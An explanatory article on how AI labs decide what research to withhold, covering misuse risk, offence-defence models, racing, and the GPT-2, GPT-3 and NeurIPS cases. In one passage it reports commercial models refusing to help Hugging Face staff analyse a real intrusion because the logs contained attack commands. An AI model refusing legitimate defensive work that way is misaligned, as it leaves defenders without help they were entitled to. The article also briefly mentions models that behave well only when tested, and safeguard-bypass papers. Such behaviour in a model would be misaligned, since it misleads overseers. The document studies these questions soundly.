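# Publication norms at AI labs, and how career incentives and staff expectations limit restrictions on publishing

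## What does it mean for an AI lab to withhold research?

An AI lab withholds research when it keeps back any part of a result that it could have released. AI labs are the companies and institutes that build large AI systems and employ researchers to improve them, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A lab may publish a result as a paper, release it as a product without a paper, share it in a memo that a few dozen colleagues can read, or leave it in a file that nobody opens again. Publication norms in AI, which matter most at these labs, are the shared expectations and formal rules about what research to release, when, and to whom.

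Machine learning researchers have long shared their results openly, but the largest companies have been moving away from this practice. In June, The Information (2026) reported that Andy Konwinski, who co-founded Databricks and Perplexity AI, wanted academics to publish more open research because frontier companies, which build the most capable systems, had cut back theirs.

### How results reach the public

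A new result in machine learning usually appears first as a preprint, a paper posted online before formal review. Most preprints go to arXiv, a free server. The authors then send the paper to a conference, where volunteer reviewers accept or reject it within a few months. In most sciences a journal article is the mark of success, but in machine learning a paper at a leading conference counts for as much or more. NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences, received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). It accepted 5,290 of the 2025 papers, about a quarter, according to its fact sheet (NeurIPS, 2025). Journals take papers all year round, but NeurIPS (2026) gave 88 journal papers a place at its 2026 meeting so that more people would notice them.

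A paper describes a method, but someone who wants to repeat the work also needs the code, the training data and often the trained model itself, a file of learned numbers (the "weights") that anyone with a copy can run or modify. Companies also publish technical reports alongside new models. They write and edit these reports themselves and don't need a conference to approve them.

Researchers release preprints quickly because formal review takes months, and in a field this crowded somebody else is probably working on the same idea. A preprint lets them put a date on their claim. Their openness is more a matter of principle. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, attribute it to two aims: spreading the benefits of research across society, and letting researchers criticise and build on one another's work. Brent Hecht, a computer scientist at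 Northwestern University, told Axios, in *Computer science's public safety question*, that his field had long considered openness "a fundamental good". Researchers have also defended it against publishers. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) describes the backlash against *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a journal that put its articles behind a paywall.

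Conferences then began to ask for code. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) reports that ICML, the field's second-largest conference, introduced an explicit code-submission policy in 2019. *What is the Impact of Releasing Code with Publications?* (Zhou, Brunke and colleagues, 2023) found that the share of papers with code at major machine-learning, robotics and control conferences at least doubled between 2016 and 2021, and that papers with popular code tend to be highly cited.

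Code sharing started from a low level, though. *How many preprints have actually been printed and why* (2023) found code for only 11.3% of the 46,937 AI-related preprints in its sample, using an index called Papers With Code. The index favours recent work and the sample reached back to 2008, so the true share was probably higher. Across the whole computer-science sample, peer-reviewed venues had accepted 79.7% of the preprints with code. The code may not be why they were accepted, since researchers with a strong paper have more reason to tidy up their code and post it.

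For the biggest models the habit has largely gone. In Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index that Stanford's institute for human-centred AI compiles each year, the most capable models are also the least transparent. Of 102 notable models from 2025, Stanford HAI counted 81 whose developers did not release the training code and 4 whose training code was open source. In 2020 the two groups were about the same size. The commonest form of release, for 47 of the 102, was access through an API, an interface through which customers send requests to a model that stays on the company's computers. (The list is a hand-picked set from the research group Epoch AI, so these are patterns among prominent models and not a census.)

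### What, when and to whom

Whittlestone and Ovadya split the decision about releasing research into three choices: what to release, when to release it, and to whom. People often argue about "open" and "closed" research as if those were the only two options.

A lab can share a complete working system, the trained model, the code, the data, or a paper with more or less detail. It can easily release some of these and withhold others. For example, DeepSeek and Meta let anyone download major models, yet Stanford University (2025) rated both companies "quite opaque" in an index of how much developers disclose.

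On timing, a lab can publish at once or impose an embargo, a fixed delay between finishing a paper and releasing it. It can also reassess the risk every couple of months, or wait for an outside event, such as another group publishing the same thing. Another option is staged release, which means putting out weaker or less detailed versions before stronger ones, as OpenAI did in 2019 with its text generator GPT-2.

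A lab can share its work with everyone, with people who apply and pass a check, or with a few trusted groups. Structured access means letting outsiders use a system under conditions without giving them the system itself. A lab can also give different audiences different levels of access to one product. In September 2026, OpenAI said it would release its Astra model broadly but limit the strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

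Suppose a team at a lab finds a way to copy anyone's voice from five seconds of speech. The team could release the work in at least four ways.

| Release | What | When | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | Paper, code, data and trained model | The day the team finishes | Everyone |
| Paper only | The method, without code or model | The same day | Everyone |
| Warning first | A private warning, then the full paper and code | Warning at once, paper after six months | Banks and phone companies, then everyone |
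| Access only | Use of the system through a website, plus a short announcement with no method | After internal tests | Vetted customers; everyone can read the announcement |

If the lab releases everything, a swindler who cannot program may be copying voices within days, as soon as someone builds a simple app around the model. But if the lab publishes only the paper, the swindler needs an engineer who can rebuild the system. The private warning is an example of coordinated disclosure, which means telling those who can fix a flaw before telling the public. The lab eventually publishes nearly as much this way as it would under full release, but the banks get six months to stop trusting voices on the telephone.

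An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information, and Ovadya and Whittlestone distinguish three kinds. A product hazard comes from software that people can use directly for harm, a data hazard from detailed material such as code or a trained model, and an attention hazard from merely pointing people towards an idea. The access-only plan gives away the least, but it still creates an attention hazard, because any swindler can learn from the announcement alone that five seconds of speech is enough. The four plans cannot be ranked neatly from open to closed, because the warning-first plan is the slowest of the three that publish the method, yet it shares more than the paper-only plan.

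Ordinary academic practice is not fully open either. Whittlestone and Ovadya point out that few researchers always publish a running system, and many leave out the models, data or code needed for straightforward replication, often for practical or commercial reasons.

Two announcements show how much one company's decisions about withholding research can differ within the same field. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two new attacks that the company's researchers had found with an AI model. One was on HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, and cut the expected number of operations needed to recover the smallest key from about 2^64 to about 2^38. The other worked on a weakened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners. It then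 published full papers, demonstration code for the HAWK attack and the model's written reasoning on AES. It could publish this much because neither attack threatened a system in use.

In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, after first telling the US government. They restricted access to the findings and withheld the methods and exact dates of discovery. They told the public that newer US standards do not have these weaknesses and that everyone should switch to those standards soon.

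### Why a lab may withhold

The risk of misuse is the reason behind the December decision, and it is the easiest reason to defend in public. Some labs assess this risk through pre-publication review, in which internal or external reviewers consider whether a result should be released and in what form. Google said in 2019 that it reviews the potential for abuse before making its research available.

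A lab may also withhold research to avoid speeding others up. This applies mainly to capabilities research, which makes AI systems more able, rather than to safety research. A technique that halves the cost of training a model, for example, helps every lab that reads about it. A lab might withhold the technique to stay ahead of a competitor, or because it thinks the whole field is already moving too fast for anyone to make it safe, and outsiders can't tell which from the decision alone.

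Trade secrets are closely related but broader, since they cover data, customers and engineering details that would never have appeared in a paper. They can also affect what people outside the company publish. Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators, who test AI models for dangers, could make public. The companies feared that evaluators working inside the companies would pass proprietary information to rivals.

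Labs also withhold research for reputational and legal reasons. A paper on how often a product fails may embarrass the company that sells it or help someone who is suing it. Training data may contain personal or copyrighted material, and a contract with a partner may forbid release. It can be hard to tell why a company withholds something. Ten of the 13 companies that Stanford University scored disclosed none of the key information on environmental impact, such as energy and water use. It is hard to see how knowing a company's water use would help an attacker. The companies may dislike the publicity, or they may fear that a rival could work out the size of a training run from the electricity it used.

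Several of these reasons can apply to one paper, and the lab can mention only the most respectable one. Whittlestone and Ovadya warned early on that without established procedures for such decisions, labs could use the risk of misuse as an excuse for keeping advances to themselves.

### Hazardous results and protective results

Safety-relevant research is research whose release affects safety, and it includes both hazardous and protective results. Hazardous results could help someone do harm, such as a method for breaking encryption or the voice copier. Protective results are ones that other people need in order to prevent harm, such as a way to detect copied voices or evidence that a model behaves well only when it is being tested. Restricting hazardous results may protect people, but restricting protective ones may endanger them, because other labs go on making a mistake that someone has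 already found, and regulators and customers trust a system that they should not.

The dispute between labs and outside evaluators is about protective results. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what a lab regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. According to Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, Anthropic said that evaluators it has worked with before decide for themselves what to publish, though it keeps a right to review and sign off on reports from new firms. OpenAI said that it usually removes secret details and that reviewers can say when it has made large cuts. If they do, readers will know that something is missing, but not whether it was a trade secret or a warning.

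Stanford HAI notes that missing training code makes it harder for outsiders to reproduce results and check companies' safety claims.

Some results are both hazardous and protective. With the December cryptography findings, the companies could separate the warning from the method a thief would need. Banks could act on the warning alone because standards for replacing their encryption already existed. A paper on how to get past a model's safeguards is harder to divide, because developers of other models need the details to repair their own safeguards, and an attacker can use the same details as instructions.

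At a company, the leadership formally makes these judgements. Its rules can cover people as well as papers. Under a need-to-know rule, only staff whose work requires a piece of information may see it. A non-disclosure agreement forbids staff to reveal confidential information, and a non-disparagement agreement forbids them to criticise the employer, whether or not the criticism involves confidential information. Garden leave is a paid period after resignation in which a person may not work for a competitor.

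On paper, a lab's leadership has a great deal of control over publishing, but it depends on researchers whom rival labs would like to hire. This suggests that staff whose careers rest on publishing, and who joined the lab expecting to publish, limit what leadership can restrict. That claim still needs testing. If it is right, a lab that tightens its rules too far will meet resistance or lose people, regardless of its contracts.

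## When does publishing hazardous research do more harm than good?

Publishing a hazardous result does more harm than good when it helps attackers more than defenders and the other benefits of openness don't make up the difference. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) breaks the comparison between attackers and defenders into questions a lab can ask about a particular paper. It uses "attackers" for anyone who would deliberately misuse the research and "defenders" for anyone who would try to prevent that.

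### What attackers and defenders gain

Some attackers would get the knowledge without the paper, because they could discover it themselves or learn it from one another. Shevlane and Dafoe call this counterfactual possession, and the more common it is, the less difference publication makes. The other attackers gain only if they can understand the paper and have whatever else the attack needs, such as computing power. A paper therefore gives the most help to people who are skilled enough to use a method but not to invent it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in this range depends on what the lab releases. Code helps weak programmers, for example, while a trained model helps people who can't afford to train one.

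A public warning also adds little if defenders already know about the problem, as a large internet platform with its own AI researchers may. If they don't, publication may put more people to work on a fix, but this helps only if a fix is possible and reaches the people at risk. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. He wrote that no simple and fully effective remedy existed short of giving up master keys, and landlords would have had to change the locks building by building.

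Researchers often say that if they don't publish, somebody else will. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave this out of the calculation and ask researchers to consider what decision they would want the whole field to make. The ethicist Thilo Hagendorff argues in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (2019) that people imitate restraint, and that a rival's discovery is only likely, not certain. These are good reasons for a field to adopt a norm, but they are weaker for a single lab whose competitor ignores the norm and will publish next month.

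### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows how the questions fit together. Suppose there are 100 potential attackers, 80 of whom would find a method anyway, and half of those who have it succeed. If the lab doesn't publish, there are 40 successful attacks. If it publishes, all 100 attackers have the method. If defenders then use the paper to cut the success rate to 30%, 30 attacks succeed, ten fewer than without publication. If no fix exists, 50 succeed, ten more than without publication.

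The table adds two variations.

| Situation | Successes if the lab withholds | Successes if it publishes |
|---|---|---|
| 80 would find the method anyway; publication leads to a fix | 40 | 30 |
| 80 would find it anyway; no fix exists | 40 | 50 |
| Only 20 would find it anyway; publication leads to the same fix | 10 | 30 |
| 80 would find it anyway; defenders would make the same fix without the paper | 24 | 30 |

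In general, publication reduces the number of attacks when the success rate afterwards is lower than the old success rate multiplied by the share of attackers who would have had the method anyway. Defenders need to push the success rate below 40% if 80 attackers would have had the method anyway, and below 10% if only 20 would have, so a fix that justified publication in the first row is far too weak in the third. The example treats all attacks as equally harmful and ignores the time a fix takes to arrive.

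### Why computer security may be a poor guide

Coordinated disclosure is the usual practice for software flaws, and Shevlane and Dafoe think it often makes sense there. Programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. Software flaws are also plentiful and fairly easy to find, so attackers may well discover them without help.

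AI researchers borrowed these arguments when they began to debate whether to release text generators. But AI can imitate people, so an attack may exploit an ordinary social habit instead of a flaw in code. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of criminals who used synthetic speech to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. The fraud worked because people recognise one another by voice, a useful habit that nobody can patch as they would software.

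Software that detects synthetic speech might help, but someone would have to monitor calls to use it, and it would flag some real callers. Attackers can also adapt. The developers of Grover, a generator of fake news articles, found that after their detector filtered its output, the remaining articles were harder to detect. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They based this on general features of the two fields and did not count cases.

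Biology may be an even harder case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity, and that AI may increase this advantage. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) accepts that restricting access concentrates power and may slow the search for countermeasures, but doubts that openness is better on balance for biological risks.

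Embargoes on newly found flaws have become less reliable in computer security. According to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim agreed to a five-day embargo on a flaw in Linux, a widely used operating system, so that distributors could prepare patches. Others who had independently found the same class of flaw published it within hours. No distributor had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within a day. Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes an article calling for much faster patching and more investment in automated repair. Faster discovery makes secrecy less useful, because more attackers will find the flaw anyway, but it also means publication may come before any fix. Even a known fix can take a long time to install, as with the December cryptography findings.

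### Whom does withholding delay?

Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether attackers would get the knowledge even if it weren't published. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, asks how long attackers would take to get it and compares their wait with the defenders'. The paper is about releasing trained models, but the reasoning also applies to methods. Commey assumes that each group finds a substitute at a constant rate, λ per year, so its average wait is 1/λ years. The chance that the group still has no substitute after *t* years is then e^(−λt). If the withheld item has usefulness *q*, releasing it now adds q × e^(−λt) to the group's expected capability at that time.

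In one of Commey's examples, attackers would take five years on average to find a substitute and defenders eight months. Measured one year ahead, release adds about 0.82 units of capability to the attackers and 0.22 to the defenders, so it helps the attackers nearly four times as much. If the two times were swapped, release would favour the defenders by the same margin. So if the item is equally useful to both groups, withholding it hinders the group that is slower to find a substitute more, and that may be the defenders.

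A lab can try to avoid the problem by giving defenders a head start. This works only if defenders finish deploying their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Suppose defenders need two years on average and attackers three months. A one-year head start then succeeds about 11% of the time, and extending it indefinitely raises that only to 11.1%.

Some evidence on how long the wait might be comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which compared models that anyone can download with models that companies keep on their own computers. On a set of narrow cybersecurity tasks, two downloadable models matched closed ones released four and five months earlier. In AISI's 2025 evaluations, the gap was six to ten months. Commey cautions that a gap between release dates is not the time a particular attacker needs, since an attacker must also choose targets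 and break into them.

He also describes a case in which restrictions slowed the defenders. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into some of its systems. Its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. They finished the work with a downloadable model running on their own machines.

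To see which release policy does best overall, Commey ran his model with 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Keeping permanent control of access was best in 18.3% of them. That figure fell to 7.7% when he narrowed the ranges of the assumptions and rose to 32.3% when he widened them. These percentages are not probabilities, and nobody has yet measured the quantities needed to settle a real case, including how long skilled attackers and ordinary defenders take to find a substitute.

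### Openness and competition between developers

Research can also do harm without an attacker if it makes developers race. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, examined what happens when developers promptly release their code and publish freely about their methods. He expected the short-run effects to be mostly good, because more people could use existing techniques at little cost. He was less sure about the medium run. Companies that cannot profit from their ideas may spend less on research, but researchers who share ideas waste less effort repeating one another's work. His best guess was that a single lab choosing to be more open would speed up progress.

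His long-term concern was systems that match or surpass human intelligence, and whether their designers could control them. If every developer has the same algorithms, the leader's only advantages are its computers and data, and more labs stay close behind. Suppose making a finished system safe takes six months. A lab with a year's lead can stop to do that work and still be first, but a lab with a month's lead would be overtaken by a less careful competitor. A safety measure that slows the system down creates the same problem.

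Bostrom also saw long-run benefits in openness, which makes it less likely that a small group will keep the gains from advanced AI for itself and lets outsiders work on safety. He thought outsiders might improve safety more than performance, because developers get plenty of objective feedback about performance but can more easily fool themselves about safety.

Bostrom's verdict therefore depends on what a lab is open about. He thought that sharing safety techniques was clearly good if it didn't reveal too much else, and he generally welcomed openness about goals and governance. He saw mixed effects from openness about capabilities, which helps society prepare but may intensify the race. He worried most about sharing science and source code, though less so while advanced AI was far off, because early results would spread anyway before it arrived. A lab could start open and close later, but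 then its early openness wouldn't guarantee that it would share the benefits. Bostrom called his analysis preliminary, and he didn't say when a lab should make the switch.

In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) uses a game-theory model to show how a public warning can lead a rival lab to speed up its research. In the model, a lab finds that its system has a dangerous capability and can tell the public. A warning prompts defenders to protect themselves, but a rival may infer that the lab is ahead and work faster to catch up. Advanced labs have more to lose from this, so they warn less often. In one numerical illustration, 18% of advanced labs with a dangerous finding report it, compared with 28% of the others, and a public warning makes the rival speed up 61% of the time.

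Such warnings can still make everyone safer. If a lab's only reward is a lower chance of an accident that would hurt it too, it will warn only when it expects the protection to outweigh the harm from a faster race. A large enough outside reward, such as publicity or a subsidy, can lead the lab to issue warnings that do more harm than good. When Ding also lets the lab report confidentially to a narrower group of defenders, the rival speeds up after only 8% of public warnings. All these figures follow from assumed costs and benefits, and nobody has observed them in real companies.

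### Hagendorff's criteria

Hagendorff uses "forbidden knowledge" for knowledge that is too dangerous to share freely, and proposes five criteria for assessing it:

- how much harm it could do, from a minor injury to one person to casualties across a society;
- how soon people could use it for harm;
- how easily they could get access to it;
- how much skill they would need;
- how readily others would notice that the knowledge or its misuse had appeared.

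The voice copier from the previous section would look dangerous on most of these. Hagendorff also argues that the risk rises with each step from releasing an idea to a finished product. The developers of Pluribus, a program that beat professional poker players, stopped partway. They published pseudocode, a simplified outline of the program, but withheld the working code to protect poker players and online poker companies.

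These criteria measure how dangerous the knowledge is, not how much good it does to withhold it. Hagendorff considers harm most imminent when people already have the knowledge, which is when Shevlane and Dafoe think secrecy achieves least. A lab could reasonably use Hagendorff's criteria to pick out papers that need a closer look, but it would still have to ask what publishing them would change.

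### The case for openness

Shevlane and Dafoe consider only security. They acknowledge that a paper that fails their test may still be worth publishing for other reasons, such as economic growth, scientific progress and public control over science.

Publishing lets other researchers check alarming claims. In 2018 Michal Kosinski and Yilun Wang published a study in which software inferred people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. They argued that withholding the findings could prevent people from protecting themselves and legislators from acting. Hagendorff thought the risk of misuse called for more caution, but he reports that John Leuner later repeated the study and confirmed its findings. Leuner kept the source of his own data secret to limit misuse. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a similar compromise, with four levels of disclosure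 meant to let researchers show their evidence without giving others a dangerous capability.

Supporters of openness also say that published attacks lead to better defences, but a recent count suggests that this doesn't happen reliably. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, went through the papers cited by 16 reviews of AI security and privacy and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defences. At security conferences, attack papers outnumbered defence papers by about two to one. Zhang argues that this is because an attack has to work only once to be publishable, while reviewers expect a defence to hold against every attack. The count probably understates the work on defence, since companies often keep their protections private, and one good defence can stop many attacks.

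*Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) looked at 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. Only eight took specific protective steps, such as reporting a flaw, limiting access or giving defenders tailored advice. The share was 15% whether or not the researchers had released their code or prompts. Other people may have built defences after reading these papers, but a lab can't assume that this will happen.

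The argument that publishing helps defenders is more convincing when attackers clearly have the method already. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) measured how people can influence which web pages AI search tools cite. The researchers published because companies were already selling this service, and because they thought defenders needed the measurements more than manipulators did. They withheld the templates for generating the posts. Researchers who want to publish have an interest in concluding that publication helps defenders more, but in this case readers can at least check whether companies sell the service.

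Publication also affects who holds the power that research creates. Krakovna (2016) wrote in *Clopen AI* that many people justifiably feared concentrating the power to build human-level AI in a few hands. CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, quotes Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, in an analysis of open models. He considers a few companies' control over what people read and see a greater danger than the misuse of open systems. His argument is mainly about models, and it is weaker for a paper whose chief use is to attack people. But secrecy also hides what a lab is working on, and Shevlane and Dafoe point out that outsiders need to know this to hold the lab to account.

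## How did publication restrictions in machine learning begin?

Restrictions on publishing in machine learning began with a few public experiments between 2018 and 2020, most of them at OpenAI. Before that, researchers shared papers, code and models without a formal check on whether the work could do harm. For his Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Toby Shevlane followed three of the experiments as they happened: the releases of the text generators GPT-2 and GPT-3, and the ethics review that the NeurIPS conference introduced in 2020. Between 2019 and 2021 he held 42 interviews with 37 people from universities and company labs, most of whom appear under pseudonyms. Most of the researchers he emailed never replied, and he suspected that those who did were unusually interested in risk or publishing.

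### The warnings of 2018

In February 2018, Miles Brundage and colleagues, mainly from Oxford, Cambridge and OpenAI, published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that the same AI system can often be used for good or harm, and that new methods spread fast because other researchers could reproduce many algorithms within days or weeks. They therefore proposed looking into pre-publication risk assessment and asked whether researchers should delay or withhold some findings. They left that question open and expected any such limits to be hard to enforce.

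One of the group, who worked at OpenAI, later told Shevlane that "talk is cheap" when it comes to publication norms. OpenAI had promised in 2015 to publish its work, and it still published most of its AI research. But in a charter it adopted soon after the report came out, it said it expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. According to Shevlane, no other prominent lab was making this argument in public at the time. OpenAI didn't explain how it would decide which papers to hold back.

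The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) went further in November 2018. MIRI is a non-profit in Berkeley that does theoretical work on how to build a superintelligent AI system safely. It made its research "non-disclosed by default", so its researchers now needed a reason to publish a result. MIRI feared that its work might inadvertently "spark capability advances", and that other AI researchers might use its ideas to build powerful systems before anyone knew how to control them. Brundage and colleagues, by contrast, had worried mostly about criminals and propagandists.

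Shevlane considers MIRI's policy the closest thing the field had to a blanket rule. Such a rule saves an organisation from having to judge each paper, but it also means outsiders can't tell whether MIRI's policy kept anything dangerous out of circulation. At the end of 2020, MIRI reported limited progress on the research directions it had been most excited about and said it was considering a change of strategy.

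### GPT-2 and staged release

GPT-2 learned by guessing the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet. A user typed an opening, and the program kept adding likely next words. It turned two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes into a news story that included a biologist from the University of La Paz. Its methods weren't new, but no earlier program could continue a story so well.

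OpenAI's staff spent much of 2018 trying out the language model on their own computers. A senior member of the lab, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, remembered asking colleagues whether "deep fakes for text" were something to worry about. Some people told him not to release the model before the American midterm elections that November. A month or two later, he used it in an airport to generate false stories about Theresa May and Brexit, and about the singer Miley Cyrus shoplifting, and was startled by how good they had become.

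On 14 February 2019 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-2 and released the smallest of the model's four versions. It withheld the three larger versions, the training data and the training code. It said it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or produce abuse and spam in bulk. OpenAI also said it wasn't sure the decision was right.

Cameron told Shevlane about two further motives. The first was to give the field practice. AI was improving quickly, and he thought the field wouldn't be ready when publication norms really mattered unless it started changing them now. The second was that OpenAI wanted to be the first to frame the subject. In January a team at Google had listed "generating realistic, long articles" among the exciting uses of a similar method, and OpenAI expected Google to release its work in the usual way.

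In May OpenAI began to call its approach staged release, meaning that staff would watch how people used each version before releasing a larger one. The table shows how the release proceeded and gives model sizes in parameters, the learned numbers that make up a model.

| Date in 2019 | What OpenAI released | What others released around then |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | The paper, some code and the smallest model (117 million) | Nothing comparable |
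| May | The second model (345 million); selected partners could study the larger ones | Smaller versions of Grover, a fake-news generator, with its training code |
| August | The third model (774 million) | A copy of the largest GPT-2, by two students |
| September | Nothing | A model of 1.6 billion from Salesforce, and the largest Grover |
| 5 November | The largest model (1.5 billion) | |

Some people welcomed OpenAI's caution, but many researchers were annoyed. One group accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention, and others suggested that it rename itself "ClosedAI" (Crootof, 2019, *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*).

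Machine learning usually advances in small steps, so it is hard to say when a model becomes dangerous. One researcher joked on Twitter that GPT-2 had beaten the previous best result on a standard test by 0.8 points, adding, "So it's dangerous now." The warning also sounded like the lab that built GPT-2 was claiming credit for unusually powerful work. University researchers already felt that company labs marketed their papers better and collected more than their share of citations. The lab had even let journalists try the model before other scientists could.

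Researchers also thought that studying the model's risks was their job. A postdoctoral researcher told Shevlane that people would understand its good and bad uses only if many of them could try it. A PhD student at Berkeley agreed, but said that once open study has shown that people can misuse a model, "it's too late". OpenAI gave four outside groups access to the larger versions before everyone else, so that they could study disinformation, terrorist use, bias and the detection of machine-written text.

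Other researchers didn't think misuse was their problem. The most senior researcher at a large company lab told Shevlane that knowledge is ultimately good for the world, and a PhD student thought responsibility lay with society as a whole. Shevlane found this view convenient for the people who held it. A trained model is a working tool as well as knowledge, and researchers usually can't explain what goes on inside it.

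### The imitators

Staged release could work only if others who could build a similar model also held back. The Grover team, from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit lab, partly held back. When the team asked OpenAI for access to GPT-2, OpenAI offered only a restricted demonstration that didn't suit their research, so they built their own model and trained it on news articles. People rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than human-written propaganda.

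Rowan Zellers, who led the work, told Shevlane that "the biggest danger is not releasing it", because researchers would then have no way to prepare defences. His team still held back its largest generator until September, partly to avoid upsetting colleagues who thought it was dangerous. In the meantime, he sent it to researchers who asked by email, after looking them up on Google.

In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had copied the largest GPT-2 and would release his version unless someone changed his mind. The work had taken him about 200 hours, and Google had given him free computing time that he valued at around $43,000. Jack Clark, OpenAI's head of policy, called him and explained how propagandists might use the model, but Leahy still leaned towards releasing it.

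Then a researcher at MIRI argued instead that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm, but that the field needed to get used to letting people take their time when they were worried about something they had made. Leahy changed his mind at once and kept his model private. It turned out to be much weaker than GPT-2. The episode suggests that researchers may accept a restriction for the sake of a norm even when they doubt that the particular model is dangerous.

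Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, graduate students at Brown University, did release their copy in August. They too had first wanted to study GPT-2 but couldn't get access to it. They used $500,000 worth of free computing from Google, though they wasted most of it, and Gokaslan thought a patient person could have done the job for under $10,000. In at least two cases, then, denying researchers access led them to build and share what OpenAI was trying to contain.

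Google's cloud business was generous to researchers because it wanted them to train large models on Google's chips, and for a while that was the easiest way to copy GPT-2. Its competitor Nvidia then published code for training such models on Nvidia's chips but withheld its own trained model. Cameron believed that Nvidia withheld the model to avoid bad publicity.

Salesforce, a business software company, released its model in September. Its researchers defended the decision at length, arguing that scientists can't be expected to regulate themselves and that defenders needed the model to prepare. They had consulted staff at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and civil society groups together, and had answered its questions about the risks of publishing. When Shevlane asked to see their answers, Salesforce told him they were confidential.

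Some companies timed their model releases to follow OpenAI's. Hugging Face promised not to release a bigger model until OpenAI had. AI21, an Israeli company, also kept to OpenAI's schedule, although it thought the risk of fake news was exaggerated.

By November OpenAI had found little sign on public platforms of the flood of machine-written disinformation it had feared, and it released the full model. Cameron admitted that the copies had contributed to the decision. Shevlane estimates that it took about four to seven months before an attacker could download a similar model, and he calls staged release a partial success. It isn't clear what the delay achieved. Propagandists may have had little use for GPT-2 at any size, or OpenAI may have missed some of what they did with it. Models as large as the biggest GPT-2 had also been public for less than three months when OpenAI reached its conclusion.

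### GPT-3: selling access and keeping the model

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as GPT-2. Training it took an estimated $5 million of computing power, so a student could no longer copy it during a vacation. OpenAI's researchers delayed the paper for some months, which Cameron said was one of the few things they could do to avoid hastening human-level AI. They published it in May 2020 without a blog post and filled it with graphs to make what he called "a really big, dull paper".

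In June 2020, OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 through an API. By then it was a for-profit company with a $1 billion investment from Microsoft. Because the model stayed on OpenAI's computers, the company could vet developers, scan what they wrote, and cut off anyone who broke its rules, for example by using GPT-3 for targeted political messaging. With GPT-2, OpenAI could only release a version or wait, but the API let it allow some uses, forbid others, and change the rules when it discovered a problem, as it did when users of a storytelling app wrote sexual stories about children.

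The API also made money, and Shevlane thinks OpenAI created it mainly for commercial reasons. Controlling access to the model let OpenAI both block misuse and charge customers.

The launch undid the effect of the dull paper. In July early customers began posting demonstrations of GPT-3 writing working software, and tweets mentioning GPT-3 peaked at about 900 every three hours. Leahy, who had gone on to work on such models full-time, was furious that OpenAI had shown everyone how much could be gained simply by making models bigger. He called this "potentially one of the most dangerous things anyone has done, ever". The API restricted access to the model, but OpenAI had published the general method. That method was still little use to anyone without the money and engineers to apply it. In February 2022, about two years after OpenAI had trained GPT-3, Shevlane knew of no comparable model that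 people could freely download.

Academics fared better with GPT-3 than they had with GPT-2. More than 15 universities joined an access programme, and from November 2021 researchers could use GPT-3 without OpenAI's approval. But they couldn't alter the model freely, look at its internal workings, or examine its training data. BigScience, a large collaboration that Hugging Face organised, cited these limits as a reason for building its own open model.

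### The NeurIPS experiment

Conferences can also restrict research, because researchers need to publish at them to advance their careers. In 2019 NeurIPS accepted several papers that drew ethical complaints, including one on generating a picture of a person's face from a recording of their voice. For 2020 the organisers asked all authors to add a broader impact statement, a short section on the work's possible benefits and harms to society. They also let reviewers flag a paper for a separate ethics review. Brent Hecht and colleagues had proposed the statements in 2018 because authors tended to describe the benefits of their work and leave out the harms.

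About 90% of the papers included a statement of some substance, and these averaged seven sentences. Many authors resented the exercise or felt unqualified for it. One wrote in a survey, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Their objection was reasonable, because most NeurIPS papers improve general methods that thousands of later systems may use in combination. The method for training neural networks that underlies modern AI appeared in a 1986 paper, whose authors could hardly have foreseen chatbots.

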